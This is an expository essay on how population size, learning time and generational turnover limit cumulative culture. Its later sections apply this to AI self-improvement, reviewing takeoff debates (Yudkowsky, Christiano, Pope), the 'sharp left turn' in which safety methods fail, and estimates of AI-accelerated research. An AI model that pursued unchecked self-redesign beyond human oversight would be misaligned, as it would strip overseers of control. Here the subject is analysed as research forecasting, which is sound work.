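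The evidence that Tasmanians lost skills is less clear for fishing than for bone tools. One archaeologist has argued that the fish bones at Rocky Cape came from the stomachs of seals, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished there. Henrich replies that it would be just as puzzling if they had never learned to fish. But a society can't lose a skill it never had, so the case for decline depends mainly on the bone tools. Kremer notes that Tasmanians probably invented a simple boat about 4,000 years ago, long after they became isolated.

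Nobody has measured α or β for a real tool, although Henrich hoped that archaeologists would do so by having people learn to make replicas. Until they do, we can choose values that make almost any skill survive or disappear at a given population size. So his model shows how isolation could have caused the losses, but it is much weaker evidence that isolation did cause them.

### Whether people copy the best

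Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, mainly object to the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. Many studies suggest that children in small societies learn most skills from their parents. Simulations show no link between population size and skill if children learn only from their parents or always copy whatever is most common.

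Vaesen and his colleagues also think people have more ways to respond to a loss than the model allows. Suppose a community that catches 100 fish a day with nets loses some of its best net-makers, and its catch falls to 90. Instead of giving up nets for something simpler, it could practise more, trade with its neighbours or accept the smaller catch, which might be enough if it now has fewer people to feed.

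In their reply, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, point out that Henrich had already included learning from parents in 2004. If people copy the best person only a fraction q of the time, and their parents otherwise, then

Δz = q[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)].

Skill changes more slowly, but the threshold stays the same unless q is zero. Henrich and colleagues add that people in small societies typically learn from their parents first, then switch to someone else if they see that person is much better. This seems more realistic than either extreme.

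However, their equation assumes that children lose nothing on average when they copy their parents. If those copies are as imperfect as copies of the expert, and the expert is still β ln N above the average, the change becomes −α + β(0.577 + q ln N). If α/β is 7 and people copy the expert half the time (q = 0.5), the threshold rises from 616 learners to 616², or about 380,000. The dispute over who learns from whom therefore matters more than they imply in their reply.

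The two sides also disagree about Tasmania. The archaeological record there contradicts the models' predictions, according to Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), a summary of the critics' paper. Henrich and his colleagues left their answer for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on that one case.

### Experiments and toolkits

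Laboratory experiments give the idea better support. In 2013 Maxime Derex and his colleagues showed people how to make arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, then had them design their own in groups of two, four, eight or 16. Larger groups improved their designs more often and were more likely to keep making both the simple arrowhead and the more complicated net.

In 2014, Michael Muthukrishna and his colleagues reported two experiments in which each participant could learn from either one or five members of the previous "generation". In one, beginners had to reproduce a picture with image-editing software. Over ten generations, performance improved steadily when participants could learn from five people, and did not improve when they could learn from only one. The other experiment began with people trained to tie complicated knots, and this skill declined faster across generations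 when each learner could learn from only one person.

In Caldwell and Millen's 2010 experiment with paper planes, by contrast, volunteers gained nothing from being in larger groups. This may be because a paper plane is so easy to copy that a single good example is enough.

These experiments used far fewer people than the societies Henrich was writing about, but in his model the effect depends on the ratio between population sizes, so going from two people to 16 should have the same effect as going from 1,000 to 8,000. However, choosing whom to copy is easier in a laboratory, because volunteers can see at once whose design scored best, while foragers may have to judge a hunter's skill from a few lucky or unlucky trips.

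Evidence from real toolkits is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 groups of farmers and herders and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts toolkit complexity better than population size does. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a conclusion by Collard and colleagues that more than two-thirds of tests don't support an effect of population size.

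Henrich and colleagues reply that many of these tests used census population, when their theory is about the number of people who share information. A small band may learn from dozens of others. This objection is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test, since nobody can easily count who learned from whom in the past. Together, the experiments make it likely that people learn better when they have more people to learn from. It is much less certain that population size explains why a particular society gained or lost its tools.

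### A lifetime is only so long

Even perfect copying takes time. In 2011 Alex Mesoudi published a model in which each generation has to relearn what earlier generations discovered before it can add anything. As knowledge accumulates, people spend more of their lives learning and less inventing. Eventually learning takes up all the available time and progress stops.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose people have L years for learning and inventing, each unit of knowledge takes c years to learn, and there are K units. Each person then has L − cK years left for inventing. If N people each add r units a year, the gain per generation is

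rN(L − cK),

which reaches zero when

K = L/c.

If people have 50 years to learn and each unit takes a hundredth of a year, or about four days, the ceiling is 5,000 units. A larger population reaches this ceiling sooner but doesn't raise it, because the formula doesn't include the number of people.

Progress stops at this ceiling because nobody has time to add more knowledge. Unlike the ceiling from imperfect copying, it applies even if nobody forgets anything.

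Mesoudi also considered inventions that make learning easier. If c halves, the ceiling doubles. To keep the same share of each life free for inventing, people would have to halve c every time knowledge doubled. Improvements sometimes come close to this. Calculus took exceptional mathematicians decades to develop, but many teenagers now learn it in a year or two, without having to study the clumsier methods it replaced. But a field needs a steady supply of such simplifications to avoid the ceiling.

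### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones found signs that learning costs, a problem he called the "burden of knowledge", already affect inventors. In a 2009 study of American patents from the last quarter of the 20th century, he reported that inventors' age at their first patent had risen by about 0.6 years per decade. Inventors had also become less likely to switch fields between patents, and the average team had grown by about 17 per cent per decade.

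A separate 2010 study by Jones looked at Nobel prizewinners and other famous inventors. Those at the end of the 20th century started producing major ideas about eight years later in life than those at its beginning, and they weren't more productive at older ages to make up for it. Someone who starts at 31 instead of 23 and works until 60 loses more than a fifth of their inventing career.

People may start later for reasons other than how much they have to learn. Universities can demand longer degrees because more people are competing for jobs, and senior scientists may control the money young ones need. Larger teams could also reflect more expensive equipment or cheaper travel. But these factors don't explain as easily why inventors switch fields less often.

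Physics offers some further support for Jones's view. He and Bruce Weinberg found in 2011 that physicists did their prizewinning work unusually young while quantum mechanics was new, and at older ages afterwards. Young physicists in the 1920s had less to learn because much of the older theory was no longer relevant to the most important problems. A new theory can therefore reduce the burden of learning until people have added so much to it that it is just as hard to learn.

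### How people raised the ceiling

Writing raises both kinds of ceiling. A learner can copy an expert who is far away or dead, so N in Henrich's model may include authors from many centuries. Readers can also look up details they would otherwise have to memorise, which lowers c. But they still need to know enough to recognise what they need, and some skills are hard to learn from a page. Written instructions for a bone-tipped arrow might have preserved the design through a few bad generations, although the first people to follow them would probably have made poor arrows.

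Schools make learning faster and easier by giving children trained teachers and putting topics in a sensible order. They also take up years that people could spend inventing. An extra year of school helps only if it makes students' remaining years productive enough to make up for the lost one, and each further year leaves them less time to use what they learned.

Specialisation has probably raised the ceiling most, because no single person now has to learn everything. Suppose everyone in the example above learns 1,000 units of shared knowledge, such as reading and basic mathematics, and then specialises. Each person has time for 4,000 more units. With ten separate fields, a society can hold

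1,000 + (10 × 4,000) = 41,000 units,

about eight times as much as one person could learn. With a hundred fields it could hold 401,000.

A society can't keep adding fields indefinitely unless its population also grows. If each field needed 616 learners to keep its skills alive, a thousand fields would need 616,000 specialists. The world has far more people than that, so coordination will probably become a problem before a shortage of people does. Specialists have to learn enough about one another's fields to work together, which leaves them less time in their careers for their own.

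## Generational turnover and the spread of new ways of thinking

Specialists who have spent years mastering a field have a reason to resist ideas that would make their training less useful. The physicist Max Planck claimed in his autobiography that a new scientific truth usually prevails because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it, rather than because the opponents are persuaded. People often shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time," and sociologists call it Planck's principle.

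Planck described an example of cohort replacement, in which a population's ideas change because younger people replace older ones. This could happen in science because older scientists don't change their minds. It could also happen because established scientists keep others out, either by controlling money and journals or by being so eminent that newcomers prefer to work on something else. A stubborn scientist delays only their own conversion unless they also have influence, in which case they can delay a whole field.

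### How long replacement takes

Suppose careers last 40 years and people retire at a steady rate. If everyone who joins a field accepts a new idea and none of the incumbents do, the share of the field that accepts it after t years is t/40. Half the field holds the idea after 20 years. If a share c of the incumbents convert at once, this becomes

c + (1 − c)t/40.

When c is ½, half the field accepts the idea at the start and three-quarters accept it after 20 years. The table also includes a case where nobody converts at first but a tenth of the remaining holdouts change their minds each year.

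| Years | Only newcomers accept it | Half the incumbents convert at once | A tenth of holdouts convert each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 10 | 25% | 63% | 74% |
| 20 | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 30 | 75% | 88% | 99% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At this rate of conversion, the idea reaches half the field in a little over five years. Growth in the field also speeds the spread. If the number of people joining the field rises by 5 per cent a year, newcomers make up half of it after about 11 years, even if no incumbent converts. Deaths and retirements therefore set the pace only when a field grows slowly and its members almost never change their minds.

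### After a leading scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied what happened to small areas of biomedical research when a leading scientist died. The study started with 12,935 elite life scientists, chosen for large grants, frequent citations, patents, prizes or membership of a national academy. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61.

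Azoulay and colleagues defined each scientist's subfields with an algorithm that groups medical papers by their wording and subject headings, ignoring who cites or works with whom. The 452 scientists who died had been active in 3,076 subfields. The researchers matched these with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive, then compared how the number of papers changed after each death. The two sets had followed similar trends beforehand, so the deaths probably caused the later differences.

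Papers by the dead scientists' former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. The co-authors had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, so the total rose by around 5 per cent, although that estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no change. The increase in papers by everyone else was concentrated among influential ones. The number that ended up in the most-cited 1 per cent rose by about 38 per cent, with no clear change in the bottom three-quarters.

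Most of the outsiders had done little or no work in the subfield before. They tackled its main questions using newer research from elsewhere and generally added to earlier findings without overturning them.

These results support the view that established scientists keep others out, since the new papers came from people who could have written them earlier. But the scientists rarely did this by controlling resources. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had sat on US National Institutes of Health grant review panels, and another three had edited journals. Outsiders moved in mainly after the most eminent scientists died, which suggests that they had been reluctant to compete with those scientists. Outsiders also seemed to move in less when the dead scientists' former co-authors sat on grant panels or held much of the subfield's funding, though not all of these differences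 were statistically clear.

The study doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. It also concerns ordinary research, whereas Planck was probably thinking of scientific revolutions. The outsiders wrote fewer papers on other subjects, so their total output didn't rise. The deaths therefore affected the direction of research more than the amount. Most of the effect came from scientists who died relatively young, which is some evidence against the idea that very old scientists hold their fields back.

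### Darwin, oxygen and moving continents

In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested whether older scientists were slower to accept evolution. They followed the written opinions of 78 scientists for ten years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Among the scientists who had accepted evolution by 1869, older ones had converted about as quickly as younger ones, but the minority who still rejected it were almost ten years older on average. Hektoen International, a journal of medical history and culture, therefore slightly overstates the result when it reports that age had no influence.

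The wider history also counts against Planck's view. According to the historian Edward Larson, nearly every biologist accepted evolution by 1880, only 21 years after Darwin's book. Under the simple model, just over half would have accepted it by then if only newcomers had been persuaded. But over the same period, biologists became less convinced that natural selection was the main cause of evolution. They returned to it in the 1930s and 1940s, after combining it with genetics. A generation that had grown up with a correct theory rejected it for decades, so new generations don't automatically favour the truth.

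In two other scientific revolutions, the first converts weren't especially young. The earliest French chemists to accept Antoine Lavoisier's theory of oxygen, in the 1770s, were middle-aged men who knew him well. Younger chemists began to convert faster than older ones only after 1785, when the theory was already winning.

The sociologist Peter Messeri found a stronger version of this pattern among 96 North American earth scientists of the 1960s. Those who had accepted by 1963 that continents move were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who hadn't. The difference reversed after measurements of the sea floor made the theory respectable. The physicist James Trefil writes that earth scientists as a whole then accepted it in less than five years.

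Messeri's explanation is that supporting a controversial idea is risky, and established scientists are best able to bear the risk. Younger scientists may find the idea just as convincing but wait until it is safe to say so. If he is right, many of the scientists deterred by eminent opponents are young, and an idea may need an eminent supporter to get started.

Planck's own experience doesn't illustrate his principle well either. By his account, his work on heat seems to have been generally accepted little more than ten years after he first tried to win support for it. Ludwig Boltzmann, who helped persuade other physicists, was 14 years older than Planck.

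But scientists eventually accepted all of these theories. If senior scientists had permanently suppressed a good idea, historians might never have heard of it, so these cases could understate how much harm senior scientists do.

### What changes as scientists age

Even if older scientists can accept a revolution, they may be slower to notice and use smaller new ideas. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) reports that from the age of 41, professors cite increasingly old literature. Active professors still published about three papers a year after 50, so they weren't just doing less. This suggests that they move away from the newest research, but they may cite old papers because they know them better, not because they object to newer ones. The data also come from different people at different ages, who may have worked differently all their lives.

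*Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* analyzes the wording of nearly all biomedical papers since 1946 and finds that younger researchers are more likely to build on new ideas. The teams most likely to do so have a young first author, who usually does most of the experimental work, and a more experienced last author, who usually runs the laboratory. This suggests that experienced scientists don't mainly suppress new ideas, and they may help younger colleagues choose which ones are worth trying.

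In 2026 Haochuan Cui and colleagues reported in *Science* that researchers produce more novel but less disruptive work as they age. Here, a novel paper connects existing ideas in an unusual way, and a paper is disruptive if later researchers cite it without citing the work it built on. According to Nautilus' *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time?*, the researchers think scientists become attached to the ideas they built their careers on. This makes those ideas harder to give up, but experience also helps people notice links between them.

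The finding about disruption depends on a contested measure, which *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects outright. One reason for caution is that scientists now cite more papers than they used to, so they are more likely to cite both a discovery and its predecessors. This can lower disruption scores even if the discoveries are just as original.

### Whether adults change their attitudes

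Research on attitudes gives more support to the view that people don't change their minds. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compared two theories. In one, people update their views when they encounter new information. In the other, early experience gives them settled views, and their survey answers vary around these for temporary reasons.

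Suppose two people answer the same yes-or-no question three times, a couple of years apart. Anna first says no and then yes, while Ben first says yes and then no. If people update their views, Anna is more likely to say yes the third time, because she has changed her mind more recently in that direction. If their views are settled, the order doesn't matter, and both are equally likely to say yes. This leads to the equation

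third answer = a + b[φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer],

where a and b are constants and φ is the weight on the more recent answer. Settled views predict a φ of about ½, and lasting changes push it towards 1.

When Kiley and Vaisey applied this to 183 questions in a large American survey, the results fitted settled views somewhat better. Most changes in people's answers didn't last. Lasting changes were more common among younger people, and more common on prominent public issues than in private attitudes. Kiley and Vaisey later used a different method on more than 500 questions and found stronger evidence for settled views.

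However, a few years may be too short to detect slow changes. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six long-running surveys to argue that early experience has lasting effects but people can still adapt after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* reports that sociologists generally agree that some adults change their views substantially but most attitudes rarely change permanently.

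This is only indirect evidence about cognitive tools. Someone can keep the same attitude to marriage or religion for life without encountering anything that clearly refutes it. But a geologist who believed in fixed continents had to explain the new measurements, and an accountant who rejects a faster method has to do extra work. Adults probably change more readily when their old way of thinking keeps failing at something they care about.

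### How binding the limit is

Waiting for generational turnover slows the spread of some ideas by a few decades, but it explains little of why cognitive tools improved so slowly over thousands of years. Europeans took about three centuries to replace Roman numerals, or more than seven 40-year careers. Even if no adult had ever switched, new generations could have completed the change much sooner, so other obstacles must have mattered more.

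People can also build on an idea long before most of their colleagues accept it. Leibniz published his calculus in 1684, and within about ten years a handful of mathematicians, including the brothers Jacob and Johann Bernoulli, were using it to solve new problems. Turnover therefore limits how quickly a whole society benefits from a tool more than it limits how quickly someone invents the next one.

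Waiting for generational turnover also limits invention when a tool is useful only if many people share it, or when newcomers need jobs and money from people who reject it. Even then, the wait lengthens each round of improvement but doesn't necessarily reduce the feedback gain, k. A 20-year delay hardly matters if the next important tool would have taken three centuries anyway, but it is a serious bottleneck if people could otherwise invent one every five years.

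### Tools that adults can pick up

Adults can quickly learn a tool that adds to what they already know. John Napier's logarithms, published in 1614, turn multiplication into addition, so anyone who could add and look up a number in a table could use them almost at once. Henry Briggs and Johannes Kepler did not have to give up any mathematics they already believed to use them. Briggs, a professor in London, was in his fifties when he visited Napier in 1615 to work on improving them, and Kepler was also in his fifties when he published his own tables in 1624.

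Learning is harder when a new idea conflicts with an old one. In *Cognitive science and science education*, the psychologist Susan Carey describes a paradox in science teaching. People understand new information by fitting it into what they already believe, but science teachers often have to replace those beliefs. For example, many people think a moving object needs a constant push to keep going, which fits nearly everything they have seen. A student who memorises Newton's laws may still rely on the old idea outside the exam. Experts have a similar problem when a new theory contradicts the one they use every day, and they have more work to redo.

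Some skills depend on early experience for biological reasons as well. The psychologist Elissa Newport found that, among deaf adults who had used American Sign Language for at least 30 years, those who first learned it after the age of 12 still made more grammatical mistakes than those who grew up with it. Reading depends less on early experience, because learning to read as an adult changes the brain in nearly all the same ways as learning as a child. Imitation may depend on early experience even more than language does, if Heyes is right that children build the ability from their first months.

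Adults can switch to a new script quickly when circumstances are favourable, as Turkey's change of alphabet shows. In November 1928 its parliament replaced the Arabic script with a Latin one, and newspapers and government offices had to adopt it within weeks. Only about one person in ten could read, so few people had an old habit to replace, and the law ensured that those who learned the new letters had something to read. Still, many people who had grown up with the old script kept using it for private notes.

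## How far the precedent carries over to AI systems

When an AI company finds a better way to build its models, it can replace every old copy within days, while changes in human culture often take hold only as older people retire. AI systems also avoid several other limits on human culture, so the history of writing or schooling may be a poor guide to how fast they could improve. How poor a guide it is depends on which limits held people back most and whether AI systems share them.

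### Limits that AI systems escape

| Limit | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a skill | Each learner rebuilds it over years, with errors | A company can copy a trained model exactly |
| Changing the learning process | Nobody has redesigned the brain's algorithms | Engineers rewrite training methods routinely |
| Speed | A new generation takes decades to train | A new model takes months |
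| Lifespan | Careers last about 40 years | Models don't age |

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine how it responds. Copying the file that stores them copies all of the model's skills at once. Nothing is lost, so p is 1 in the formula for a culture's stock of skills, K = a/(1 − p). The copy also needs no time to learn these skills, so the limit set by a human lifetime doesn't apply to it.

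Exact copying has a drawback, because the improvements in Henrich's model come from learners' varied mistakes. Thousands of copies of one AI system are more alike than thousands of apprentices, so they are more likely to try the same ideas and overlook the same errors.

An AI model can't simply reuse the weights of a model with a different design. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected this to make it very hard for AIs to share what they had learned, while Hanson expected designs to converge. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of their predictions, judges that Hanson was clearly right. Most developers settled on one basic design, the transformer, and they can sometimes combine two versions of a model by averaging their weights. Improvements can therefore spread between companies, as cultural improvements spread between people, instead of staying inside a single machine.

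AI has no obvious equivalent of the brain's protected level, because engineers can change the training method, the network's design and the data, and a capable enough AI could too. But they may not know which changes would help. Engineers can read every weight in a model but don't know what most of them do, so they usually change its training and measure the result. In this respect a model is more like the human ability to imitate than like a bow, whose maker can see how it works.

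The burden of knowledge is also much lighter for AI systems. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion word fragments, more than a person could read in 4,000 lifetimes of full-time work. Models need far more text than people do to learn the same things, but they can process it in months.

### Skills passed from model to model

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparison of learning alone with learning from an expert. One copy of a medium-sized model practised by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Another copy learned from about 800,000 examples, mostly solutions written by a much larger model. On a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, the first copy solved 47 per cent of the problems and the second about 73 per cent. The second copy still did worse than the larger model, so the experiment shows that models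 can pass on skills, but not that the skills accumulate.

In 2024, Jonathan Cook and his colleagues tested cultural accumulation in much simpler agents, on tasks such as memorising a sequence or finding a short route between several points. Each generation could watch the one before it and also explore alone. After several generations, the agents outperformed others that had learned within a single lifetime from the same total experience. This happened only when training balanced copying with independent learning, much as in the simulations of how human brains and culture grew together.

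Passing on strategies doesn't guarantee improvement. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had groups of 12 language-model agents play a game in which any gift doubled in value for the recipient. Over ten generations, the most successful half of each generation passed their strategies on to newcomers. Groups that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous and richer, while groups that used GPT-4o did not.

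These experiments are evidence that machines can have a cultural ratchet, but that is a long way from recursive self-improvement, because none of the agents redesigned the way they learned.

### Limits that AI systems share

Ideas also get harder to find in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures the efficiency of algorithms by how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. It uses estimates that this efficiency has tripled each year while research effort has roughly tripled. In the equation used earlier for chips, dA/dt = cSAᵃ, technology eventually grows 1/(1 − a) times as fast as research effort. Equal growth therefore puts *a* at about 0, compared with 0.8 for chips and roughly −2 for the whole economy. With *a* at 0, a constant research effort would improve algorithms by the same absolute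 amount each year, so the percentage growth rate would keep falling.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and his colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and the final training of its models only 10 per cent. A company with a million AI researchers would have to divide its chips among them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to study whether extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power. Their results suggested that they can in one version of the model, but not in the other, which allowed for experiments growing along with the largest models.

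Some better algorithms are useful only to developers with enough computing power. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues consider

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T stays at 10, capability can't rise above 100, however good the algorithms get.

Companies can use the income from better models to buy more chips, much as better farming once fed more inventors. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, far faster than any human population could grow. But this growth needs money, electricity and public consent. According to figures cited by Cunningham and his colleagues, at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

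Experiments take time as well. In Yudkowsky's 2008 equation, growth reaches infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this can happen only if the length of each round of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the first round took a year and each later one took half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds would fit into two years. If every round took at least a week, at most 52 would fit into a year. Growth could then still be extremely fast, but it couldn't reach infinity at a finite date.

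### If nothing is protected

Yudkowsky argues against the precedent on the grounds that all the historical data come from a process whose most important part stayed fixed. In a passage that *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes, he imagines minds that run a million times as fast as ours. They would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds and could live through the time from Socrates to Alan Turing in about 21 hours. He argues that it would be odd to expect them to take 18 months to double the power of a chip just because human engineers did.

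Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while the methods that kept it safe stop working. His main example is humanity. Our brains evolved for life as foragers, and later turned out to be good enough to get us to the moon.

This is a strong reason not to project past rates of progress onto systems that can redesign themselves, but a weaker reason to expect an explosion, because removing the tightest limit speeds things up only until the next one takes over. Yudkowsky seems to have misjudged which limit that would be. In 2008 he guessed that an ordinary desktop computer could run a mind about as smart as a human's, and he expected algorithms to matter far more than computing power. But from 2012 to 2020, the computing power used in AI projects doubled about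 every six months. Most of the progress depended on this added computing power, and a program can't get more chips just by rewriting its own code.

### A neglected ability

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects more gradual change, accepts that humans overtook other apes very quickly in evolutionary terms. In 2018 he argued that this happened because evolution had not been selecting for scientific ability. Chimpanzees gain little from being better at designing technology or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would have greatly improved these abilities may have gone unused for millions of years. Once such changes helped our ancestors survive, they could evolve quickly.

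*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales jump overnight. AI companies are unlikely to leave such an easy gain unused, because they look for usefulness. Christiano therefore expects AI to be mediocre at improving itself before it is good at it. He predicts that world output will double within four years before it first doubles within one, though he gives a faster takeoff roughly a one in three chance.

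Yudkowsky replied that human abilities turned out to be general. The brain that evolved for chipping flint and outwitting rivals could also design a nuclear power station, with cultural tools but no new biology. He thought AI developers could stumble on a similarly general ability, but granted that the path should look at least somewhat different when they seek it on purpose.

Christiano's explanation of the human leap is plausible, but AI companies can neglect abilities too. They can most easily improve the abilities they can measure, such as writing programs that run. The ability to judge which research questions are worth years of work is much harder to measure, so it could still improve suddenly and by a large amount.

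### Keeping what each lifetime learns

The AI researcher Quintin Pope explains the same leap differently in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. Human culture lets the next generation keep some of it.

Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution, even if it preserves only a ten-thousandth of what people learn. He assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one update. Human progress sped up sharply when culture began preserving learning that would otherwise have been lost, and Pope thinks AI developers have no comparably large waste to remove. He argues that the best known way to get a capable model from a given amount of computing power is to train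 one large model rather than millions of tiny ones.

Each new model does usually start from scratch, but reusing the work that went into earlier ones wouldn't help much. Suppose each model uses four times as much computing power as the one before. All the earlier models together then used

1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ... = 1/3

as much as the newest, so even perfect reuse would add only a third.

*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* replies that Pope misdescribes evolutionary history. Animals also pass on some of what they learn, such as routes among pigeons and sponge use among dolphins, so the human change was less sharp than he suggests. His account of AI is also incomplete. Current models learn from what they read and try during a task, but they don't normally update their weights, so most of this learning is lost when the task ends. They can leave notes and code for later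 sessions, much as people used writing before they had any other way to store what they knew. An AI that kept what it learned from millions of tasks might therefore improve in a way that resembles the beginning of human culture.

Pope thinks rapid progress could still come from AIs that contribute to AI research or look for data to train on. He expects either to be less abrupt than the human leap, because neither would suddenly release a process thousands of times faster than the existing one.

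### A new kind of library

In 2025 Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* that large AI models are cultural and social technologies, and that it is a mistake to think of them as intelligent agents. Like writing, print and markets, they let people use information that other people have gathered. A language model summarises an enormous amount of human text and makes it available on request. If that is all it does, writing and numerals are an excellent precedent, and we should expect large effects that take decades to spread, while people keep supplying the new ideas.

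The description fits how models begin, since developers train them mainly on human writing. It fits less well when a model practises on problems with checkable answers, as one of DeepSeek's models did, because the model learns from its own successes and failures. Models can also run experiments, which books can't. And calling a model a technology doesn't settle how fast it will improve.

### AI at work on AI

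The best evidence for choosing between these views comes from AI companies, and most of it is self-reported. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either leads or collaborates closely with people in more than 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic reported no area in which Claude works without human involvement.

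These figures show who does the work but not how much faster it gets done. People still slow it down. Anthropic also found that its AI agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Without those waits, the same sessions could finish up to five times as fast. OpenAI claims to have built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days, but it warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such measures.

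Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report that accompanied the model in September, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. METR then made an outside estimate, after working with the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to an Argentine press report, Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. This is less than a doubling, so the two findings are compatible.

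METR's estimate is the best available, but outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic could censor confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, which covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

A smaller test suggests that AI still isn't good at improving on work that people have already refined. Programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made the training 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports that METR asked six AI models to improve on the record of March 2026, with up to $10,000 of computing power, and that they made only small contributions. People need roughly 16 hours of work to gain a further 1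 per cent, and they spend most of that time on ideas that fail.

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI agents to robots that help pick apples. Robots that reach only the low branches clear them quickly, and are then of little use until someone builds a taller robot. A burst of progress may therefore end even when AI caused it.

So far this looks most like Christiano's prediction, since AI has sped up research modestly but still needs a lot of supervision. It also fits Pope's view that AI research is a more likely source of rapid progress than a repeat of the human leap. It counts against treating models only as a kind of library, because a model can lead a quarter of its owner's research. Yudkowsky's view is still largely untested, because no AI yet redesigns itself without people.

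### Estimating the feedback gain

Cunningham and his colleagues try to work out whether the loop can sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate that tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points to a model's score. On their figures, the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes research into further improvements at least 15 per cent more productive.

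Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out at about 9 per cent per point. Multiplying the links in the loop gives a feedback gain of

k ≈ 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6.

The 1 means that 1 per cent more research effort eventually improves algorithms by 1 per cent, and the 6.5 converts better algorithms into points. Each improvement would then lead to a total improvement about two and a half times its own size before the chain ended.

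Two of these numbers are very uncertain. Cunningham and his colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But Cunningham and his colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms as a whole are improving tenfold a year, not threefold. The table shows how much these differences matter if research effort triples each year.

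| Annual improvement in algorithms | k if AI doubled productivity | k if AI quadrupled it |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Tenfold | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The highest figure is probably too high, because research effort has recently grown faster as well. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months. Still, the available numbers aren't enough to tell whether the gain is above or below 1.

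The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and recent models seem to help more per point than earlier ones. To reach the threshold, 16 points would have to make research about nine times as productive. In informal polls in October, some Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Their estimates aren't good evidence that the company has crossed the threshold, because programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Employees who work faster also don't get more chips for experiments.

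The measured doubling of pace can't settle the matter either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar threshold and points out that progress can be rapid below it, while a system above it may not yet be visibly accelerating. Cunningham and Whitfill wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Any acceleration might be limited to tasks that computers can check, such as optimising code. AI could then get much better at improving its own training without improving as much at medicine or running a business, just as people improved far more at the puzzles in intelligence tests than at arithmetic.
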